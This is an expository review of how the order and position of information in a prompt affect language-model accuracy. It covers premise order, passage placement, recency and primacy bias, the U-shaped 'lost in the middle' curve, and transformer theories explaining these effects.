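From "if A then B", "if B then C" and "A is true", it follows that C is true, whatever the order of the three statements. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, built larger problems of this kind with invented words, such as "If fum, then wozz". The model had to write out a proof, and a single invented fact or rule made the answer wrong. Each problem appeared with its rules in the order in which the proof uses them, in the reverse order, and in three shuffled orders in between. These are the results for 200 problems with twelve rules and no irrelevant ones:

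| Order of the rules | GPT-4-turbo | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|
| Proof order | 96.5% | 88.0% |
| Shuffled, closer to proof order | 76.0% | 74.5% |
| Shuffled, unrelated to proof order | 82.0% | 65.5% |
| Shuffled, closer to reverse order | 84.5% | 59.5% |
| Reverse order | 84.0% | 57.5% |

Weaker models collapsed. GPT-3.5-turbo solved 30% of the problems in proof order and at most 2% in any other.

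Proof order helps because these models reason one step at a time, in writing. When the rules appear in the order the proof uses them, the rule the model needs is always the next one on the list, and the previous step has just established its condition. In any other order, the model must search the whole list at every step for a rule it can apply. Chen and colleagues found that models tended to apply the rules in the order listed instead of searching. When a rule's condition had not yet been established, they often made up the missing fact. With GPT-4-turbo, 1.5% of proofs failed because of invented facts in proof order, compared with 10% to 12.5% in the other orders. For PaLM 2-L, a Google model, the rate rose from 8.5% to as much as 30%.

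Accuracy depended on the order of the rules relative to each other rather than on their place in the prompt. In a separate test, the researchers added ten irrelevant rules and put the twelve useful ones in a block at the beginning, middle or end. Wherever the block stood, PaLM 2-L solved between 35.0% and 36.5% of the problems when the rules inside it were in proof order, and between 16.0% and 19.5% when they were shuffled.

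Shuffling these premises preserves the conclusion but removes some useful information. A list in proof order shows the sequence of the proof's steps, which should help any reasoner, human or machine. Part of the 14-point gap between GPT-4-turbo's scores in proof order and in random order therefore comes from this hint. Comparing orders that contain no hint is a fairer test of order sensitivity. The failures still show unreliability, since a reliable reasoner would solve every version.

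The same study's results on school mathematics need more caution. Chen and colleagues reordered the sentences in 220 problems from GSM8K, and GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%. But they found each new order by trying alternatives until a model failed, so the nine-point drop overstates the effect of a typical reordering. Some of the new versions are also harder to read. In one, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in twenty-dollar bills, and after getting home he spends half of the remaining bills, triples his money and changes it all into five-dollar bills. The text then mentions that he lost ten bills on the way home. A careful reader subtracts the ten bills at the start and gets 240 five-dollar bills, but the model subtracted them at the end and answered 290. Mistakes about the order of events made up 45% of GPT-4-turbo's new errors on the rewritten problems, and it is debatable how many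 of those rewrites leave the task unchanged.

For simple chains of premises, the order effect has nearly disappeared in newer models. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT models on problems about which object is in front of or behind another. Shuffling the premises changed accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. Rewording them as well, with some relations stated from the other side, lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5.

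Order also affects performance on harder logic problems. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tested whether four reasoning models could tell if a set of conditions could all be true together. The order of the conditions significantly affected the results in every family of problems. In one family, shuffling improved the results, apparently because the original order grouped related conditions, which led the models to settle early on the wrong structure. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that reversing the premises made most models less likely to commit certain fallacies common in people. Proof order may be best for a straightforward chain of reasoning, but a problem's original order can mislead the model.

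### The passage before or after the question

Moving a passage from before the question to after it can lower a model's accuracy, even though the prompt contains the same information. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) tested 21 open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of four-option reading-comprehension questions. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the prompt gave the passage, then the question, then the options. It was 54.5% when the question and options came first and the passage last, a gap of 14.7 points.

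They attribute the gap to the causal mask, which stops each token from drawing on anything after it. When the passage comes last, the model computes the vectors for the options without any information from the passage, so those vectors cannot record which option it supports. The final position, where the model chooses a letter, can draw on both the options and the passage, but it has to match them in a single pass using those vectors. When the passage comes first, much of this matching can take place in the option tokens.

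Ok and Lee first tested two rival explanations. One was that the models had forgotten the options by the end of a long passage, but they recalled 94.7% of them with the passage last and 93.5% with it first. The other was that the format was unusual, but five solved examples in that format raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. The gap was also about the same for models with and without training to follow instructions. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because both kinds of model learned from a great deal of ordinary text, where exam passages usually come before their questions.

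They then intervened on the models and prompts directly:

| Condition | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Passage first | 69.3% |
| Passage first, options blocked from drawing on it | 42.5% |
| Passage last | 54.5% |
| Passage last, option vectors copied from the passage-first run | 60.5% |
| Passage last, options repeated after it | 62.8% |

Repeating the options is the most convincing test. The second copy can draw on the passage, and accuracy rose for all 21 models, closing more than half of the gap. Copying the option vectors from the other run, which should have had a similar effect, gave uneven results. Qwen3-4B gained 16.6 points, while the six Llama models lost about one point on average, with one losing 5.6.

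Blocking the options from attending to the passage lowered accuracy, as the explanation predicts, but it fell to 42.5%, below the level of about 54.5% expected if the block had only recreated the passage-last condition. On one set of science questions, Qwen2.5-3B scored 93% with the passage last and 24.5%, no better than guessing, with the block in place. The block evidently disrupted more than the path it was meant to cut, perhaps because the models had not been trained with such a mask.

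Comparisons between types of model also support the explanation. Flan-T5 reads the whole prompt without a causal mask, and its gap was 2.3 points. Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model that can also draw on later tokens within a block of text, scored about 78% in both orders. FalconMamba has no attention but still processes text strictly from left to right, and its gap was more than 18 points. This suggests that the cause is left-to-right processing in general, of which the causal mask is one form. Ok and Lee also cite BERT and similar models, which showed no gap, but those models scored between 21% and 24% on questions with four options, which is no better than guessing, so they had no accuracy to lose.

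The causal mask blocks information in both orders, so it does not by itself explain why putting the passage first works better. When the passage comes first, the model processes it without access to the question. The experiments show that, for these models, processing the options without access to the passage hurts performance more. The gap between the two orders also varied with the position of the correct option, from 22.4 points for option A to 9.9 for option D. The mask alone does not predict this variation, because it hides a passage that comes last from all four options.

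The effect also appears in short-answer questions. When ten of the models answered such questions about a text, putting the text before the question raised their F1 score, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 49.5 to 61.2. With four irrelevant passages added, as in a system that retrieves documents for the user, the gap grew to 15.1 points.

The gap also persists in Gemini 3 Flash, a large commercial model, when it answers immediately. With its built-in reasoning switched off, the model scored 87.4% with the passage first and 75.5% with it last. When Ok and Lee asked it to reason step by step, the scores rose to 92.9% and 90.9%. The reasoning tokens come after the whole prompt, so the model can use the options and the passage together as it reasons, instead of having to match them in one pass. The smaller models benefited less, with their gap falling from 14.7 points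 to 7.5.

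## Recency bias and primacy bias

Recency bias and primacy bias are forms of order sensitivity that have a direction. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, measure that direction with a single number, the recency gap. An experimenter places a fact at different depths in a long prompt and asks the model for it. The gap is the share of correct answers when the fact is in the last quarter of the prompt, minus the share when it is in the first quarter. A positive gap indicates recency bias and a negative one primacy bias. A gap near zero doesn't prove that the model uses the whole prompt evenly, since a model that does well at both ends and badly in the middle also scores near zero.

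Other experiments count how often a model picks or repeats an answer from a given position, whether or not the answer is right. Their results can differ from those of experiments that measure accuracy. For example, a model could tend to copy the last answer in its prompt and still be best at finding facts near the start.

Two other effects are easy to confuse with recency bias. Majority-label bias is a tendency to favour the most common answer among the few-shot examples, whatever their order. The other effect, which some researchers also call recency bias, is a preference for documents with recent dates, regardless of their position in the prompt. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) added invented publication dates to passages and asked seven models to rank them by relevance. The dates moved the average publication year of the top ten passages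 forward by up to 4.78 years, and moved one passage by 95 ranks.

### Answers copied from the last examples

Zhao and colleagues separated recency bias from majority-label bias by using a prompt in which the two favoured different answers. They gave the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 three Positive film reviews followed by one Negative review, then tested it on equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. Majority-label bias would push the model towards Positive, but it answered Negative nearly 90% of the time. It also strongly favoured Negative after two Positive examples followed by two Negative ones, where neither label had a majority.

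The model also showed majority-label bias, and usually heavily favoured the label that was more common in the prompt. When the prompt contained only one example, the model often repeated that example's label, which helps to explain why accuracy on DBPedia fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one.

The second experiment used fact retrieval, in which the model completes sentences such as "Obama was born in". Each prompt contained four completed sentences. Some repetition is correct, because a new sentence can have the same answer as an example, so Zhao and colleagues subtracted the rate at which each example's answer was right:

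| Position of the example | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model gave this example's answer | 20.7% | 19.8% | 29.9% | 26.8% |
| This was the right answer | 12.2% | 11.5% | 15.6% | 10.7% |
| Excess repetition (points) | 8.5 | 8.3 | 14.3 | 16.1 |

The model repeated the third example's answer most often, but that answer was also correct most often. When we subtract how often each answer was correct from how often the model repeated it, the last example has the largest excess. The figures come from only three sets of examples, and they differ little between the first two positions or between the last two. They are better evidence that the model favours the later half of the examples than that its preference rises steadily from first to last.

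Models that read images show a similar recency bias. In *SMMILE*, Rabow, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested nine of them on 69 medical problems in which at least one example had the same answer as the final question. Accuracy was up to 71 percentage points higher when the last example had the matching answer than when only earlier ones did. It was up to 47 points lower when the first example matched than when the matches came later. These two differences largely reflect the same effect, since an example in first place cannot also be in last place.

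Rabow and colleagues conclude that placing the most relevant example last can improve performance. However, they defined a relevant example as one with the same answer as the question, which a doctor using the model would not know. A model that ignored the image and copied the last answer would score 100% when the last example matched and zero when it didn't, so the 71-point difference is good evidence of copying, but it does not show that the model learns more from a late example.

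### Labels and options listed first

When the prompt lists the possible answers instead of showing solved examples, models often favour answers near the start of the list. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Primacy Effect of ChatGPT*, gave GPT-3.5-Turbo a text and a list of labels, and shuffled the list before every prediction. In one task, the model had to choose from 42 labels to name the relation between two things in a sentence. Reshuffling the labels changed its answer for 87.9% of the sentences, and labels near the top of the list were clearly over-represented among the changed answers. When the model classified customer messages to a bank, which was easier for it, reshuffling changed 35.7% of the answers and the bias towards early labels was weaker.

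Wang and colleagues compared these results with those of a smaller model, BERT, whose answers never changed. The comparison is of little use because they had trained BERT with a fixed output for each label, so it did not need to read the list. They also suggest that ChatGPT inherited the human tendency to favour the first items in a list, but the experiment did not test where the bias came from.

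More recent models still tend to favour the first option. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the correct answer to every MMLU question at option A, then at B, C and D, and compared accuracy across the four positions. Accuracy was generally highest when the correct answer came first. When the models had to answer immediately, the gap between the best and worst positions was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced DeepSeek-V4's gap to 1.5 points but left GPT-5.2's unchanged.

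Tests in English can understate a model's sensitivity to order. On a Chinese version of the test, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points even with step-by-step reasoning, while DeepSeek-V4's was 2.2. Li, Li and colleagues also found that models with a built-in thinking mode are nearly immune to position bias, but they tested that mode in only two DeepSeek models, one of which had little bias without it.

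The first item does not always have the advantage, since some of the model judges described earlier leaned towards the second of two answers.

### The U-shaped curve

With a set of documents, models have often done best when the useful one was at either end. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and paired each with a Wikipedia passage containing the answer. They hid that passage among others that looked relevant but did not contain it, and put the question after all of them. These are the accuracies with 20 passages in total:

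| Place of the useful passage | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude 1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy forms a U-shaped curve when plotted against the position of the answer. With no passages, it answered 56.1% of the questions correctly from what it had learned in training, and it did worse than that when the answer was in the tenth passage. The label "U-shaped" can hide large differences between models. LongChat was much more accurate when the answer came at the start and gained little when it came at the end, while Claude 1.3's accuracy varied by only about four points.

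Among the Llama 2 models, only the versions with 13 and 70 billion parameters showed the U-shaped pattern, favouring information at both ends of the input. The version with 7 billion favoured only the end. Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers found only recency bias because their models had fewer than a billion parameters.

Some of the advantage at the start could have been reasonable, because search engines put the best results first and the misleading passages in this test were in decreasing order of relevance. Liu and colleagues therefore shuffled those passages and told the models that the order was random. Accuracy fell slightly when the useful passage was first and rose slightly when it was in the middle or at the end, but the U-shaped pattern remained.

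In much longer prompts, models tend to use information near the end best. In *HELMET* (2024), which tested prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, models generally recalled facts best near the end, and often did better with facts in the middle than at the start. Some models, including Llama 3, still favoured the beginning. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) describes a recency bias in models processing 80,000-token responses from software services, such as lists of flights. Moving the relevant record changed performance by 5% for GPT-4o and by 75% for Mistral-large.

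By 2026 the U-shaped curve had become shallow, at least in short English prompts. Li, Li and colleagues repeated the 20-passage test with 500 questions per language. In English, the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 22.0 for GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023. Most models still did somewhat better when the answer was near the beginning or end. But two points is about ten questions, and the best of five positions will beat the worst by some margin through chance alone, so GPT-5.2's result is weak evidence of any remaining bias.

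The newer test was also easier, because its other passages were random instead of deliberately misleading. This probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, since the 2023 models produced a U-shaped curve even with random passages. Length is a larger uncertainty, because twenty passages fill very little of the million-token prompt that the developers of Kimi K3 advertise. Rizwan and colleagues point out that those developers published benchmark scores instead of measurements of this kind.

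### Where to put the block of examples

A developer can also move all the few-shot examples together, keeping their internal order. Chat models usually receive a system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions, followed by the user's message. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, put the same five examples in four places and tested ten open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. These are the average accuracies on MMLU:

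| Place of the examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Start of the system prompt | 68.9% |
| End of the system prompt | 69.5% |
| Start of the user's message | 68.7% |
| End of the user's message, after the question | 45.2% |
| No examples | 33.6% |

Cobbina and Zhou describe their overall results as a primacy bias, but the MMLU figures do not fit that description well. Accuracy was nearly the same, with no significant differences, when the examples were in any of the three positions before the question. A primacy bias should have made the start of the system prompt better than the start of the user's message. Accuracy depended on whether the examples came before or after the question, which resembles the earlier finding that a passage helps more when it comes before the question.

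The score without examples is surprisingly low for a group that includes models with 70 billion parameters or more, since guessing would give 25%. Some models may have answered in a format that the scoring software did not recognise. If so, the examples helped partly by showing the expected format, and part of the 24-point loss could come from wrongly formatted answers.

The best position for the examples also varied with the model and the task. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters most often did best with the examples at the start of the user's message, close to the question, but on school mathematics problems it benefited from placing them after the question.

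### Long conversations

A conversation is a prompt that grows with every message, so the latest message is always near the end. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and six tasks, performance was 39% lower on average than when the model received the original instruction in one message. The models kept about 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces together as a list, so the wording of the pieces was not the main problem.

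In one task, the user supplied two new documents per turn, and the model updated a summary with citations. The researchers had assigned the documents to turns at random, so a document's turn was unrelated to its importance. After two turns, the citations were almost evenly divided, with 48% to the first turn's documents and 49% to the second's. After eight turns, an even division would have given each turn 12.5%, but the last turn's documents received 20% of the citations, and those from the second and third turns received only 8% each. The first turn's documents were also cited more than those from the middle turns, so the pattern was again U-shaped, though it was weaker in the more capable models.

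This bias is only part of why models do badly in such conversations. Models often gave a full answer before they had enough information, then built on that answer after the user supplied details that contradicted it. In the programming and mathematics tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. The comparison does not prove that answering early caused the lower scores, since a model that waited also had more information when it first answered.

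In a further test, the simulated user ended the conversation by restating every piece of the instruction in one message. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, but it scored 90.9% when given the same list without the preceding conversation. The last message contained the complete instruction, so a bias towards recent text cannot explain the remaining 14-point loss. The earlier conversation, which included the model's own wrong answers, must have affected the result.

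Researchers have since disagreed about the cause of the overall drop. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute it to a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret them, rather than to a lack of ability. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, report that leading models still had the problem, but that training could bring models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to 92–100% of their single-message performance.

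### Which end models favour

*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that the favoured end depends on the model, the length of the prompt and the task. The experiments above fit that summary:

| Material | Favoured place | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in few-shot examples | End | GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters; nine image-reading models |
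| Labels or options in a list | Usually the start | GPT-3.5-Turbo; most models in the 2026 multiple-choice test |
| One useful passage among 20 | Both ends | GPT-3.5-Turbo, especially the start; most 2026 models, slightly |
| One useful passage among 20 | End only | Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters |
| One fact or record in a very long prompt | Usually the end | Most models tested in 2024 and 2025, with Llama 3 an exception |
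| Documents supplied over eight turns | First and last turns | Average of 15 models from 2025 or earlier |

GPT-3.5-Turbo favoured the start of a list of labels but both ends of a set of passages, and the 2026 models generally showed the same contrast. This suggests that the position a model favours can depend on the task. It can also differ between models, since the smallest Llama 2 favoured only the end on the passage task. A developer deciding whether to put the most important material first or last therefore has to test the model on the specific task.

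### When extra weight on recent text is an error

A language model should follow a corrected instruction over the original one, but it should give the last item in a shuffled list no more weight than the first. It cannot do both by always ignoring order or by always favouring recent text.

Recency bias can also produce the right answer for the wrong reason. The latest instruction is often the one in force, so a test with a simple correction cannot distinguish a model that recognises the replacement from one that favours the latest text. A better test puts another possible answer after the correction. If a group agrees to meet at six, moves the meeting to seven and then rejects a suggestion of eight, the right answer is seven. A model with recency bias would tend to answer eight, and one with primacy bias six.

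*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of long dialogues, includes problems in which a value may change four or five times and the model must give the one in force at the end, ignoring replaced values and proposals that never took effect. Another problem tests whether the model recognises that an old fact still matters. The user mentions having a cat, talks about other things for more than forty turns and then brings up lilies, which are poisonous to cats. The model needs the early remark to answer safely, even though nearly everything else in the conversation is more recent.

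*StateWise* (2026) measures both kinds of failure. After each turn, the experimenter lists the instructions still in force and those the user has withdrawn or replaced. Persistence is the share of current instructions that the reply follows. Relapse is the share of old instructions that it still follows, counting only those a reply would satisfy by chance at most 10% of the time. Without that restriction, a short reply that happened to contain no commas could count as obeying a withdrawn ban on commas.

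The persistence and relapse scores separate errors that a single accuracy figure would combine. A model that gives too much weight to recent text should have lower persistence, because it drops early instructions that still apply. Giving recent text too little weight should raise relapse. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) also studies this problem, in which withdrawn instructions continue to influence replies. Neither score proves a position bias by itself, since one instruction may be harder to follow than another. An experimenter can test for that bias by moving an instruction to an earlier or later turn, without changing which instructions are in force, and checking whether the model still follows it.

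## Why a transformer gives different positions different influence

A transformer's design gives some positions in the prompt more influence than others, even before training. Training then changes this pattern and, in at least some models, also produces components that cancel recency bias on average, although individual answers still depend on the order.

### Three tokens and uniform attention

Suppose a prompt has three tokens and attention is uniform, so that each token's new vector is the average of its own vector and those of all earlier tokens. Under the causal mask, the first token uses only its own vector, the second gives a weight of 1/2 to each of the first two, and the third gives 1/3 to each of the three. The model predicts the next token from the last position, so an input token's influence depends on how much it contributes to the third token's vector.

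After one layer, the third position contains 1/3 of each input token. The second layer averages the three vectors again, but two of them are now mixtures. The first position still contains only the first token, the second contains half of each of the first two, and the third contains a third of each. The new shares at the third position are:

- first token: 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 11/18
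- second token: 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/18
- third token: 1/3 × 1/3 = 2/18

This is a primacy bias, although neither layer favours early positions. The first token has more influence because it is part of all three vectors, while the third is part of only one.

A residual connection changes the result. Suppose each position keeps half of its old vector and takes the other half from attention. After one layer, the second position contains 1/4 of the first token and 3/4 of the second, and the third position contains 1/6, 1/6 and 4/6 of the three tokens. After a second layer, the shares at the third position are 23/72, 17/72 and 32/72. The profile is now U-shaped, with more influence at both ends than in the middle. The last token has a direct path through the residual connection, and the first token can reach the last position by more routes than the second can.

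This U-shape disappears as the network gets deeper. The table gives the shares of the first, second and third tokens:

| Layers | Attention only | Half attention, half residual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 17%, 17%, 67% |
| 2 | 61%, 28%, 11% | 32%, 24%, 44% |
| 3 | 79%, 18%, 4% | 45%, 25%, 30% |
| 4 | 89%, 10%, 1% | 56%, 24%, 20% |

Even with the residual connection, the last token has less influence than the middle one after four layers. After ten layers, the first token has 90% of the influence.

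### Depth and positional encoding

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved a general version of the attention-only result. As the number of layers grows, the first token's share of influence approaches 100% whatever the text, provided the model's weights stay within certain bounds. The softmax never produces an attention weight of exactly zero, so every later token takes in some information from the first token at each layer, while the first token takes in none from them. Restricting attention to a window of recent tokens slows this process but does not prevent it.

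Positional encoding, the explicit signal of each token's position, can counteract this primacy bias. ALiBi subtracts a penalty of m × d from each attention score, where d is the distance between the two tokens and m is a fixed slope, so each extra step back multiplies the attention weight by e^(−m). Rotary positional encoding (RoPE) rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position, so the match between them depends on how far apart they are. Wu and colleagues show that RoPE also favours nearby tokens when a model relies on the slowly rotating parts of its vectors, but much less strongly than ALiBi.

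The three-token example shows how the two effects compete. If each step back halves the attention weight and there is no residual connection, the shares of the first, second and third tokens after one layer are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, which is a recency bias. After two layers the shares are almost even, at 32%, 35% and 33%. After three they are 48%, 33% and 19%, so the first token has the largest share even though each layer gives more weight to recent tokens.

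Wu and colleagues calculated that influence under an ALiBi-style penalty peaks about t/(e^m − 1) steps before the last token, where t is the number of layers minus one. In the example, e^m is 2 and there are two layers, so the formula correctly puts the peak one step back, at the middle token. A steeper penalty (larger m) moves the peak towards the end of the prompt, and more layers move it towards the start.

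They also trained small networks on a matching task. Each prompt contained eight labelled items, followed by a ninth whose label the network had to find. The position of the matching item was random during training, so the data did not favour any position. The bias towards early items was still stronger in deeper networks. Both kinds of positional encoding reduced it, and the ALiBi-style penalty had the larger effect.

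None of these networks had a U-shaped accuracy curve. It appeared only when the researchers changed the training data so that the matching item was always first or last, and only in networks with positional encoding. A network with a causal mask and no positional encoding learned to favour the first item but not the last. So, at least in small networks, a U-shaped accuracy curve can come from the training data.

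### Three influences in trained models

In large trained models, the first token does not have nearly all the influence, although the attention-only theory predicts that it should in deep networks. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference mainly to residual connections, whose strength varies from layer to layer. In its theory, the causal mask moves influence towards the start of the prompt, a stronger residual connection keeps more of it near the end, and a positional encoding that favours nearby tokens moves it towards the end.

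They tested the theory on ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters and three collections of text. For each layer, they estimated attention's share from the sizes of the vectors that the attention and residual paths contributed. They multiplied the layers together, as in the three-token example, to predict each position's influence. They measured the actual influence by calculating how much a small change to each input token's vector would alter the probability of the predicted next token, averaged over many prompts of 256 tokens.

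They compared the two profiles by calculating the average distance influence would have to move to turn the predicted profile into the measured one, as a fraction of the prompt's length. The mean was 0.62 for the attention-only theory, 0.60 with a residual share fixed at one half, and 0.09 with the share estimated for each layer. In a 256-token prompt, estimating the share for each layer reduces the average error from about 158 tokens under the attention-only theory to about 23.

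The poor result for the fixed share fits the three-token example, where a half share delayed the first token's dominance by only a few layers. In prompts of 2,048 tokens, the layer-by-layer estimate was still the most accurate for every model, but its advantage was small for some. For one BLOOM model with 7.1 billion parameters, the distance was 0.14 with the estimated share and 0.15 with the fixed one.

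Herasimchyk and colleagues got stronger evidence for the theory from an intervention than from the match between profiles. They used the theory to predict how the influence of each end of the prompt would change if the output of every attention layer were multiplied by 0.8 or 1.2, then made those changes in six models. For BLOOM with a multiplier of 0.8, the theory predicted a drop of 1.21 percentage points in the influence of the first 26 tokens, and the measured drop was 0.74 points. All 24 predictions were in the right direction, although four of the measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero. The changes were generally smaller than predicted, probably because altering one layer also changes what later layers attend to.

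The estimated shares came from trained models, as did the attention patterns for the RoPE models, so these tests do not show that the design alone produces the U-shape. For the ALiBi models, the researchers let attention depend only on distance, not on the content of the text. The predictions were about as accurate as those for the RoPE models, which suggests that content has little effect on the average profile.

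The three influences do not guarantee a U-shape either. Herasimchyk and colleagues give a three-token counterexample in which the last token draws almost entirely on the middle one, and the middle one almost entirely on itself. The final shares of influence are about 2% for the first token, 84% for the middle and 14% for the last.

They also proved that in an infinitely deep network, the first token ends up with all the influence if attention's share, summed over all the layers, grows without limit, as it does with any constant share. If the sum stays finite, because attention contributes less and less in later layers, the other tokens keep some influence. Real models have a limited number of layers, so the theorem does not show how close any particular model is to giving the first token all the influence. It does explain why two equally deep models can have very different profiles.

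### Position bias before training

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, studied networks with random weights, where training cannot have affected the result. Random queries match no key systematically better than another, so attention is close to uniform and the three-token calculation applies almost directly. Chowdhury extended it to long prompts. Let x be a token's position as a fraction of the prompt's length, and H the number of layers. With attention only, the influence at x is proportional to:

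(ln(1/x))^(H−1) ÷ (H−1)!

With one layer, this equals 1 everywhere, so all positions have the same influence. With two layers, it is ln(1/x), which is 2.3 a tenth of the way through the prompt, 0.7 at the midpoint and 0.1 nine-tenths of the way through. A residual connection adds a separate share of (1 − α)^H to the last token only, where α is attention's share of each layer.

Chowdhury compared the theory with a randomly initialised version of Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model, on prompts of 2,048 tokens. The rank correlation between predicted and measured influence was 0.99. Removing RoPE made almost no difference, because rotating a random vector gives another random vector with the same statistical properties.

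The trained model also had a U-shaped profile. The ratio between the most and least influential positions was about 100 before training and about 1,000 after. Training also spread the influence at the end of the prompt over the last 10–15% of the tokens and added sharp peaks where one document ended and another began.

Chowdhury concludes that ordinary training does not overcome the bias built into the design. The results fit that explanation but do not establish it, partly because they come from one small model. Favouring recent text also helps a model predict the next word, which often depends on the last few, so training could have created much of the later U-shape independently of the built-in bias. Training clearly did more than preserve the original bias, because the ratio rose tenfold.

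Chowdhury and Herasimchyk's team, who proposed the two theories that include residual connections, also disagree about what counts as an explanation. Chowdhury calls the team's argument partly circular because it uses measurements from trained models to explain an effect that is supposed to come from the design. The team replies that Chowdhury's formula gives a falling curve with an isolated spike at the last token, whereas trained models show a broad U-shape.

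The size of that spike depends on α. In a 24-layer network, the last token's separate share is about 8% if attention contributes a tenth of each layer's output, but less than one ten-millionth if attention contributes half. The formula therefore predicts a substantial recency bias only when attention changes each vector slightly. Chowdhury's theory better explains where the bias starts, while the layer-by-layer estimates describe trained models more accurately.

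Wu and colleagues differ from Chowdhury on positional encoding too. Chowdhury argues that researchers who try to weaken RoPE's preference for nearby tokens misunderstand the cause of the U-shape. But the finding that RoPE makes no difference applies only to random weights. A trained model's queries and keys are not random, and Wu and colleagues found in experiments that positional encoding changed the bias of trained networks.

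### Why recency appears to grow with depth

Measurements inside trained models seem to contradict the idea that depth favours early tokens. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* measured how much the vector at each position contributed to the next-word prediction at each layer of GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama 3. The researchers moved a ten-word window through each text so that the same words appeared in every position. Recency bias increased with depth in all four models, while primacy bias was slight and faded after the early layers.

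The theories calculate how much of each input token reaches the last position, while the layer-by-layer method measures which positions the model still needs at a given depth. At the final layer, the model needs only the last position, because it makes the prediction from that position's vector. Some increase in recency towards the final layer is therefore unavoidable, and information from early tokens may already have moved into later positions.

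In the early layers, which give a fairer comparison, the last fifth of the positions accounted for 30–40% of the contribution, compared with 20% if all positions mattered equally. The first fifth accounted for more than 25% in Llama 3 and GPT-Neo but less in Phi-2, so both ends had extra influence in at least two of the models. The pattern was nearly the same when the researchers scrambled the words, which suggests that it reflects the model more than the structure of ordinary sentences.

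### Influence and accuracy

An influence profile does not measure how accurately a model uses information from each position. Neither Herasimchyk and colleagues nor Chowdhury claims to have connected the two. In the trained Qwen2-0.5B, influence differed a thousandfold between positions. In the 20-passage test described earlier, moving the useful passage changed accuracy much less, even for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The models and tasks differ, but the contrast shows why one cannot infer accuracy at each position from an influence profile.

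One reason is that the profiles are averages over ordinary text, where most tokens in the middle have little bearing on the next word. Attention in a trained model depends on content, so a middle token that contains the answer to a question can have far more influence than the average token there.

The first token can also receive a lot of attention without containing anything useful. Attention weights must add up to one, even when nothing in the prompt is relevant. In many models, the attention then goes to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink.

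### Heads that read labels and heads that suppress them

The theories above concern average text. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces how models perform one specific task, labelling a sentence by following few-shot examples. In the prompts, pleasant sentences are labelled "foo", as in "A gorgeous evening with old friends -> foo", and unpleasant ones are labelled "bar". These labels have no relevant meaning of their own, so the model has to learn from the examples which kind of sentence each label goes with.

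Each attention layer contains several heads, which compute attention in parallel with their own queries, keys and values. In Qwen3-4B, about twenty heads in the middle layers copy the class of each example sentence, such as pleasant or unpleasant, into the vector of the label that follows it, so that the vector holds both the label and the class. At the last position in the prompt, the model computes the class of the new sentence. About ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers compare this class with those stored at the labels, and copy the matching labels to the last position. About two dozen "brake" heads counteract the reader heads by lowering the score of the label that appeared most recently.

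Gao and Gao measured the strength of an answer by its margin, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the correct label's probability to the other label's, expressed in nats. A margin of zero means the two labels are equally likely, and a negative margin means the wrong label is more likely. At one nat the correct label is 2.7 times as likely as the other, and at two nats it is 7.4 times as likely.

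The reader heads have a recency bias. Their attention scores rise by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first label to the last, so the last label receives about 1.6 to 2.3 times as much attention as the first when both are equally relevant.

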